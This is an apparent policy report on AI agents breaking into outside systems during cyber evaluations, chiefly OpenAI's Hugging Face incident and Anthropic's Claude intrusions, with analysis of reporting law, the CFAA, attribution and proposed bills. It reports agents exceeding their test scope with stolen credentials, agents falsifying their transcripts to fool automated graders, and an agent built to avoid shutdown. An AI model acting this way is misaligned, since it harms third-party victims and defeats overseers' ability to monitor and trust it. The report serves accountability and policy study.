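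*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions and ends on the afternoon of 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face's countermeasures may not have been the only reason the attack ended. METR found that many of the agents' runs had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Responders should therefore be slow to conclude that their defence worked when an attack subsides.

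When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model powered them. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted downloadable one. Both guesses imply that someone was using a model as a weapon. The company did not mention that the agents might have come from a developer's own test.

OpenAI saw the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI's tests were still running, and on 19 July agents in those tests broke into more of its infrastructure and set off an alert just after noon UTC. Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later.

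OpenAI still did not connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and called Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after its own breach, and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. During the call, both companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

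### When OpenAI knew

Published accounts disagree on several dates, mostly because they describe different events. OpenAI dates the start to 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins early on 9 July. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf dates the intrusion itself to 11 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

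Accounts also differ on when the companies first spoke. Wolf and three other sources told Reuters that it was on or around 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, while OpenAI dates it to 17 July. Wolf was most likely referring to the first conversation about OpenAI's involvement, not to a routine question from a customer. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies, but did not say what they were.

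How much OpenAI knew before July is less clear. Some staff knew in May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission, and by 5 July they knew of a serious break-in on the company's own server. OpenAI says it had no evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, but concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Outsiders have since found earlier activity against Hugging Face. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two user accounts on 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the site's servers. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence agreed that it looked like a search for a way in, but found no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI said that its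 August report had already covered the 13 May event. That report describes an agent using an exposed credential to look for a file, a much milder account than the researchers'. Neither side found evidence connecting the May activity with the July attack. Stopping the May activity might not have prevented the later breach, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to examine its tests two months earlier.

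### Intrusions the victims missed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

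These models did not need to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company that scanned such packages for malware. The registry's automated security removed the package, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

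The search also missed a case. Anthropic had used AI agents to look through the records quickly, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then identified a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, about seven months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

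The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But developers run so many tests that even a rare failure will recur, and few people will read the records unless something prompts them to. Members of Congress made a similar complaint in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office. They noted that Anthropic had begun its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. They also objected that Anthropic had withheld information they had requested.

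On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the failure was in how the model used it.

Outsiders uncovered more of OpenAI's incidents. Researchers linked its agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI staff realised their models were responsible for the RubyGems activity only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it.

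In September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. They had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites, as well as Census Bureau data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, access to non-public information or changes to the agency's systems. On that evidence, the SEC visits were not a breach, but they became known only through OpenAI's own review, two months after its first disclosure.

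Hugging Face found its intruder within days, but it seems unusual. It is a technology company with its own AI-based detection and enough computing power to run a large model for the investigation. A hospital or a small water utility would have neither, and might never know it had an intrusion to report.

### What the reporting laws would have required

Platformer pointed out that OpenAI published far more than American law required. Three laws are meant to make reporting depend less on a company's goodwill. The table applies all three to the July events, although New York's law was not yet in force.

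| Law | Who must report | To which body | What starts the clock | Deadline on the July dates | Would the event qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), federal, 2022 | The victim, if it is a covered company in a critical infrastructure sector | CISA | A reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred; 72 hours | About 16 July, for Hugging Face | Probably, if the rule applied and covered Hugging Face |
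| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | The developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a "critical safety incident"; 15 days | 4 August, for OpenAI | Doubtful |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Learning of a critical safety incident; 72 hours | 23 July, for OpenAI | Doubtful |

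CIRCIA is the best fit for an intrusion that no one ordered because its duty to report depends on the damage to the victim, much like Directive 41's definition of an incident. But the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. Homeland Security was then shut down for part of the spring, so the rule was probably not binding in July.

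If the proposed rule had been in force, it would have required most companies in a critical infrastructure sector to report if they exceeded the official size limit for a small business. Hugging Face could well have qualified as an information technology company. It said on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If it detected the intrusion on Monday 13 July, its 72 hours to report would have run out on the day it went public. Its call to the FBI would not normally have counted, because the report has to go to CISA.

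CISA would have learned little on 16 July beyond what Hugging Face had already said publicly. The duty to update a report when substantial new information emerges is more useful, because Hugging Face would have had to tell CISA promptly about its 20 July conversation with OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI wanted to go public.

OpenAI was also a victim, since its agents had taken over its own server. If the law covered the company and the break-in it discovered on 5 July was a substantial incident, it would have had to report by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it was exempt, because the law excludes attacks that someone carries out in good faith at the owner's request, and OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, although not to hack that server.

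California's law is aimed at developers, but it sets a high threshold. A critical safety incident generally requires death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing published suggests losses on that scale.

One category, which requires no injury, covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. OpenAI replied, in effect, that the agents were trying to fool the automated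 graders and hardly ever human reviewers, and that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its monitors saw. California could argue that an automated grader is part of a developer's monitoring, but it would also have to show that the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore plausibly have concluded that it did not have to report the episode to the state.

If the event did qualify, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it. It went public two weeks before that. SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which did not apply here. Large developers must also send California a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement is relevant because the model behind most of the attack was an unreleased research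 prototype, but quarterly summaries are too slow to help anyone stop an intrusion.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed would have suited this case better, because it covered a model acting without a user's request if this provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's, so the shorter deadline now applies to a similarly narrow set of events. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July would have met that deadline anyway.

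In all three laws, the reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the 54 days between 26 May, when OpenAI's staff had their first clear warning, and the alert on 19 July. For Anthropic's January intrusion, the reporting period would have started in August. The laws could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a developer that searches its records may find something it has to report. METR similarly worried that a critical report of its own might make developers less willing to invite outside investigators.

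A duty to monitor tests while they run and search the records afterwards would address this more directly than a shorter deadline. The reporting threshold could also be lower for unauthorised access to someone else's computers, even when nobody is hurt. Otherwise, a state might not receive a report of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, however quickly the developer discovered it.

Victims also need to know about an intrusion, but none of the three laws requires developers to tell an organisation that their models have broken into it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the break-in to its models, and Anthropic took three days to begin notifying the organisations it had identified. At the end of July, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them.

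## Deciding whether the event is a crime, an accident or an attack

Once officials learn of an intrusion, the label they give it determines which agency can act and how much that agency has to prove.

If the event is a crime, the FBI can get a search warrant by showing a judge probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of an offence. To convict anyone, prosecutors must prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including the defendant's intent. If it is an accident, no federal agency is responsible for investigating it. The victim can sue the developer for negligence, and needs to show only that carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. If it is an attack by a foreign power, the president can turn to Cyber Command based on an intelligence assessment, without persuading a judge or jury, though international law on armed attack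 limits what he may do. To wiretap a suspected spy inside the United States, the government generally needs a special court to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and an AI agent that has escaped from a test is neither.

It is sensible to assume at first that an intrusion is a crime, because people are responsible for most intrusions. Evidence collected to the standard of a criminal court will also serve in a civil suit or a safety inquiry, whereas loosely handled evidence may be useless in a prosecution. The assumption becomes harder to defend once investigators reach a developer and learn that nobody ordered the break-in.

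FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). That test would exclude every intrusion that nobody told an AI to carry out. Patel described it as a matter of resources. The law would allow a wider investigation, since the Supreme Court lets grand juries investigate just to make sure that nobody has committed a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a broader view, saying that his department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law. If the department does not pursue these cases, most compulsory questioning will be left to Congress and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection inquiry.

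### What the hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, Section 1030 of Title 18, protects almost any computer connected to the internet. The table shows how its main provisions would apply to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

| Provision | Conduct | Required state of mind | Application to an uninstructed intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, (a)(2) | Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access | The agents entered and obtained data, but no person intended them to |
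| Fraud, (a)(4) | Entering without authorisation and obtaining something of value | Knowing access with intent to defraud | Very poor fit: the agents were cheating on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI gained nothing by it |
| Harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | No person chose the target or wanted to harm it |
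| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Entering without authorisation and causing damage | Intentional access; recklessness about the damage | Recklessness is arguable, but intentional access is missing |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Entering without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access; none for the damage | Intentional access is missing |

The lack of authorisation would be easy to prove. The law professor Orin Kerr argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) that someone who borrows a password is authorised only while acting on the account holder's behalf. He cites the case of an employee who had a key to his employer's house to feed the pets, and became a trespasser when he let himself in for another reason. OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake, and were not acting on those users' behalf.

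It is less obvious who, in law, entered the computer. On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered Perplexity's AI agent, which shoppers were sending to Amazon's website against Amazon's wishes. The court held that Amazon would probably lose its CFAA claim because the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The question was new, and the judges answered it only on the facts before them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that a person always accesses the computer and that the hard part is working out which person. At Hugging Face there was no shopper, and OpenAI had both made the agents and set their tasks, so a court that followed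 this reasoning could well decide that OpenAI had accessed the computers.

A prosecution would more likely fail on intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it had no evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach until a week after the attack ended.

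The reckless-damage provision looks more promising, but it covers recklessness only about the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) suggests that prosecutors could call it reckless to give a powerful model hacking tasks with its safeguards off and a restricted route to the internet. OpenAI's conduct before the attack would help them, because the company restarted its tests within days of discovering the break-in on its own server. Damage could also be hard to prove, because the Act defines it as impairing data or systems, and copying files may not count.

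Victims can sue under the Act, but they must show that somebody violated it, which raises the same problem with intent. They also need at least $5,000 in losses, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Act also rules out suits over negligent software design, which is probably the complaint that best fits an intrusion that nobody told the AI to carry out. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*.

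### Whether an agent's intention can be its developer's

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not pursue a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute. Kiran Raj, another former senior official there, agreed it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that ran it, the Los Angeles Times reported.

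Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that any long account of the OpenAI incident would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

This is a strong comparison because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, and treats the employee's intention as the company's. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer who has litigated hacking cases, told TechCrunch that an AI agent's intention could not be attributed to a company in this way, because an agent is unlike an employee and victims of OpenAI or Anthropic would probably fail to show that a language model intended to hack them. Dickinson Wright points to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law,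 which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. That makes it harder for OpenAI to disown what its agents did, but it does not help prosecutors prove intent, because an instrument has no intention that could be attributed to the company.

According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the oral argument in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" In their ruling, the judges left the question open for agents that act without a user's instructions.

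Ohm and Bailey may disagree less than it seems. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm told the same hearing that AI agents were exposing gaps in the law, and that he proposed amending the CFAA. His comparison is better evidence that Congress should change the law than that prosecutors could win under it now.

Other lawyers think repetition changes the answer. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it hadn't known its models might do this, and that another occurrence would be at least "knowing". By late August, Meta had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in disclosing a serious containment failure, according to LawAI (2026). Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department has statutes it could use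 against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

Repetition does make recklessness easier to prove, because a reckless person must usually know of a serious risk and take it anyway. It would also help a plaintiff suing for negligence, who must show that the harm was foreseeable. But a company can know that one of its next hundred thousand tests may go wrong and still not intend any particular break-in. Kajunju's argument would be strongest against a developer that repeated a test after an escape without fixing the cause. Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, so a developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid finding out would also be at risk.

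Prosecutors also have discretion over charges. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Techdirt, they would be keener to bring them if the agents had come from a Chinese developer or had hit critical infrastructure. If the developer were Chinese, some officials would probably want to call the same conduct espionage or an attack. The label would then depend on the developer's nationality before anyone had established whether a person gave the order.

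### The Morris worm

The government faced a version of this problem in 1988. On 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show how weak network security was, and he meant the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would block it by faking the answer, so he programmed it to install another copy one time in seven regardless. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until machines at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

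Nobody was in charge of the response. Morris and a friend at Harvard tried to send anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that few people received them in time. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm overnight and circulated fixes. Other sites disconnected themselves for safety, which also cut them off from the fixes.

Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where victims could report incidents and experts could coordinate repairs. The centre could help a victim without knowing whether a student or a foreign government was to blame, and CISA's asset response follows the same principle.

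A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the CFAA's damage provision, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that only the access had to be intentional. The judges relied partly on the history of the 1986 Act, in which Congress had changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" for access because it did not want to punish people who entered someone else's files by mistake or through carelessness.

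The analysis on Mondaq cites *Morris* to support charging an AI company, because the worm spread without further direction from its author. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car. In both cases, however, the defendant meant to gain access. Morris wanted his worm to enter computers he had no right to use, and Porsche chose to send the update. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its agents to break into test software.

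*Morris* would therefore be a good precedent against a criminal who sends AI agents into a company's network and causes far more damage than planned. If an AI agent broke in without being told to, the case would probably help the defence more than the prosecution, because the judges explained that Congress had deliberately left careless access out of the offence.

### The argument that no new category is needed

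Several officials and security experts think governments can deal with AI-driven attacks the way they deal with other attacks. On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools such as ARTEX and PentAGI that use language models to automate stages of an attack. MeriTalk reported, without giving a number, that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure companies. CISA said the tools let attackers work faster, target more organisations and use more routes, but did not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit.

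Its advice was therefore familiar. Organisations should expose fewer systems to the internet, patch the riskiest flaws first, divide their networks, and keep logs where an intruder can't alter them. They should also decide in advance who has the authority to order an attack contained. Deciding this early matters more as attacks speed up. John Harmon of the security company Elastic cited the company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic sells defensive software, but even if the true figure were several times longer, a response that waited for agencies to meet would start too late.

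In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), experts apply similar reasoning to AI developers. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said that companies can limit what agents are allowed to do and watch for abnormal behaviour, though this sacrifices some capability and speed. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He objected that Amodei had not explained how the network of hijacked machines would survive or evade law enforcement.

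This argument is convincing when people use AI agents to carry out attacks. The attacker intends the access, so the CFAA applies as it stands, and CISA's measures work against the agents as they do against human hackers.

The argument is only partly convincing for intrusions that no one instructed an AI to carry out. Ordinary security measures might well have prevented the one at Hugging Face, given the warnings that OpenAI missed. But CISA can't order a developer to use Hartman's controls, and better controls don't settle who should investigate when they fail or who should pay.

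Agents that nobody controls are harder still to classify. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was no chance of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves and running elsewhere, because they need machines that exist only in data centres. That is a reason to doubt that the largest models could escape control by copying themselves, but it is less reassuring about smaller ones, such as the downloadable model that Hugging Face ran on its own machines during its investigation. Defensive measures would leave uncontrolled agents fewer places to run, but would not remove those already running.

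The argument applies least to a dangerous model that nobody has yet used in an attack. Faster patching shortens the time in which attackers can exploit the flaws the model finds, but it does not help officials decide whether a developer should release the model.

### Proposed repairs

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Operators, the people or companies that run an agent, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could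 also go to court to block offenders.

For developers, this would remove the need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. A jury would have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as juries do in negligence cases. However, an oversight could then make a developer a criminal. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that society typically reserves criminal punishment for deliberate wrongdoing because the penalties are so severe. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that participants in a congressional panel in October also warned against assuming that a developer is criminally minded because its agent broke the law.

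The rule for operators could be hard to apply if the agent itself must be reckless, because a court would then have to decide what it means for software to be reckless. Hawley's outline, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, avoids this by making users liable when they deploy agents recklessly. The line between developers and operators also matters commercially. Dickinson Wright notes that one large AI provider's updated contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can move the cost of a lawsuit from one company to another, but they can't transfer criminal guilt.

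Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Congress could meet that objection by punishing anyone who recklessly lets a program break into other people's computers, whether the program is an AI agent or a worm. Such a rule might also punish security researchers whose tools escape their control, so it would need an exception for careful research.

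Hawley predicts that liability would make developers more careful about how they train their models. It could also make them less open, because executives who risked prison might publish nothing about an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Congress could reduce this problem by offering lighter penalties to developers that report incidents promptly.

Other proposals rely on civil suits. According to LaCasse, Ohm recommended letting victims of AI-driven cyberattacks sue developers and deployers under the CFAA, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for serious injury or death. Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The October panel also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear plant operators carry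 insurance and share the cost of a large accident. Such insurance would compensate disaster victims without requiring a finding that anyone had committed a crime.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame. In a negligence suit in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had ordered the attack, and each new incident would make it harder to argue that the next was unforeseeable.

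AB 316 does not remove the need to prove intent, however. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing OpenAI under California's own computer-access law, which generally requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and the nonprofit will still have to prove that OpenAI did. If the agents had no identifiable developer or operator, a victim would have nobody to sue.

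## Finding out who or what is behind it

Officials can't tell whether an intrusion is a crime, an accident or an attack until they know who or what was behind it. Investigators have decades of experience tracing human attackers. An AI agent leaves fewer of the clues they rely on, but it often leaves detailed records with the company that runs the model.

### The usual clues

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes the normal procedure. Investigators examine how the attackers worked and what malware they used, then look for the servers behind the attack. They combine this with what government and industry analysts know about why the attackers probably chose the victim. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or reports from informants. Attackers can fake almost any one of these clues, so investigators are more confident when several agree.

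| Clue | What it normally reveals | When an AI agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Who rented or controlled the servers and accounts | Weaker, because agents can work through strangers' accounts and public services |
| Tools | Which group wrote or usually uses the malware | Weaker, because agents can use public tools or write new code for each target |
| Habits | Working hours, language and recurring mistakes | Weaker, because agents work around the clock and can imitate other attackers |
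| Motive | Who gains from the attack | Misleading if no person chose the target |
| Intelligence | Orders, plans and boasts | As useful as before if people gave the orders; otherwise there are no orders to intercept |

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how infrastructure can point investigators to the wrong party. According to OpenAI, the agents used other people's credentials and retrieved stolen data through a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. Investigators following this trail would first have reached the credentials' owners and the screenshot service, neither of which was responsible. Looking for a motive would also have misled them, because someone looking for a thief or a spy would be unlikely to consider an agent trying to pass a test.

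Attackers are harder to identify by their tools when everyone can use the same ones. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker whose agent ran mainly on a DeepSeek model and downloaded public exploit code. DeepSeek is Chinese, but people anywhere can download its models, so the choice of model is weak evidence of the operator's nationality. The researchers learned so much because the agent had accidentally exposed its home directory online, including its session logs. Agents can make mistakes that help investigators, but nobody can count on that.

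AI also makes it easier for attackers to frame another group. Joe Saunders, chief executive of RunSafe Security, says in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that sophisticated false flags used to take considerable expertise and resources. AI can help attackers copy the other group's language, style and choice of servers.

In November 2026, Google reported that hackers had built AI agents that found software flaws and wrote the code to exploit them without human help. The targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking because they had used Russian in their technical documentation, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), which relays a Politico story. But anyone with a language model can write documentation in Russian. Google may have had better evidence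 that it did not publish, but describing the hackers as Russian-speaking does not identify a government behind the attack.

Some new clues show only that AI was involved. In May, Google found an exploit that contained an invented severity score and tidy, textbook-style comments, The Next Web reported. Those features suggest that a language model wrote the code, but they don't identify who asked for it.

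### Solar Sunrise

The usual clues to an attacker's identity could mislead investigators long before AI agents existed. In February 1998, intruders broke into more than 500 military, civilian government and private computer systems in a case the FBI called Solar Sunrise. The United States was then sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to its field offices, noted that the scale and timing of the intrusions had caused major concern at the Defense Department. Some of the traffic passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group at George Washington University. The timing, targets and infrastructure were all consistent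 with an Iraqi attack.

The culprits were two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who was guiding them. The FBI's *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (1998) describes how investigators found them. The Air Force notified the bureau on 3 February. Investigators obtained a court order to intercept data, used what they intercepted to get search warrants, and searched the Californians' homes on 25 February. Both boys confessed with their parents present.

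Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's infrastructure protection centre, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in 1999 that the case showed why officials should not make assumptions before investigators have gathered enough facts. He said the teenagers were hacking for the thrill of it. They had routed their traffic through several networks, one of which was near a possible war. Attackers trying to frame Iraq could have used much the same route. One clue was consistent with amateurs from the start, because the intruders were exploiting a flaw that security specialists had known about for roughly a year.

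The investigation took 22 days and led to people who could explain what they had done. Investigators tracing an AI agent might find only a rented machine. They would need records from the company running the model to learn whether anyone had given the agent its orders.

### What the model's developer can see

Most capable agents send each step of their work to a model in a data centre, and the company that runs the model logs the request against an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this splits the evidence. The victim sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them, and the company may not know what happened to the victim. Cloud providers also hold evidence, including who paid for a machine and what it connected to.

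Anthropic's records were central to a case it disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. The operators got Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. They relied mostly on open-source security tools, which would have given the victims little evidence of who was attacking.

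Anthropic could see the targets together, while each victim could see only its own intrusion. Anthropic could also see from its logs that people chose the targets, spent two to ten minutes reviewing Claude's findings before approving an attack, and decided which data to steal. This is strong evidence that people directed the campaign. If an AI had broken in without being told to, the same kind of log would contain the task it was given, such as a test question, but no order to attack the victim.

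The investigation took ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. The company attributed the campaign to the Chinese group with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes. Anthropic's report explains in detail how the operators used Claude, but not how the company connected them to the Chinese state, so outsiders can't check its most consequential claim. Anthropic can also see only how its own models are used.

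Much of the outside criticism concerned how independently Claude had acted. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought many details were plausible but probably overstated, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. If he is right, investigators should have had more human activity to trace, which would make attribution easier.

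A victim without such records may be unable or unwilling to name anyone. Taiwan confirmed in August 2026 that an attacker using AI had broken into government systems in July. Many people suspected China, but Taiwan did not say which country was responsible, according to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*.

Investigators who obtain an agent's logs can work backwards from each harmful action. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, recommends checking whether the action began with a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own reasoning. Investigators still have to interpret the result, because logs can contain false statements. Claude's operators lied about their purpose, so an investigator who trusted the stated task would have mistaken espionage for a security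 test. METR found that OpenAI's agents sometimes wrote false passages in their own transcripts.

Without an agent's logs, it is hard to tell whether anyone controls it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning signs of loss of control, including attempts to avoid shutdown and to acquire resources without permission. Outsiders are most likely to notice these two, but criminals can order an agent to do both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent instructed to run on other people's AI models and to reinfect machines it had already compromised. An outsider who saw only this behavior could conclude that the agent was acting on its own to keep itself running.

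With that agent, a developer's account records can also mislead. If the agent uses a stolen key, the account in the log belongs to another victim. If it uses an exposed model on somebody's own server, the developer may have no log.

### Matching the victim's evidence to an account

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to match a victim's evidence to a developer's records than the phone call that connected Hugging Face with OpenAI. An authorised body, such as a police force, puts a distinctive string, perhaps a made-up reference code, in something the agent will read. It then asks developers to search a short period of their logs for that string. A match identifies the account without requiring the developer to reveal other customers' conversations.

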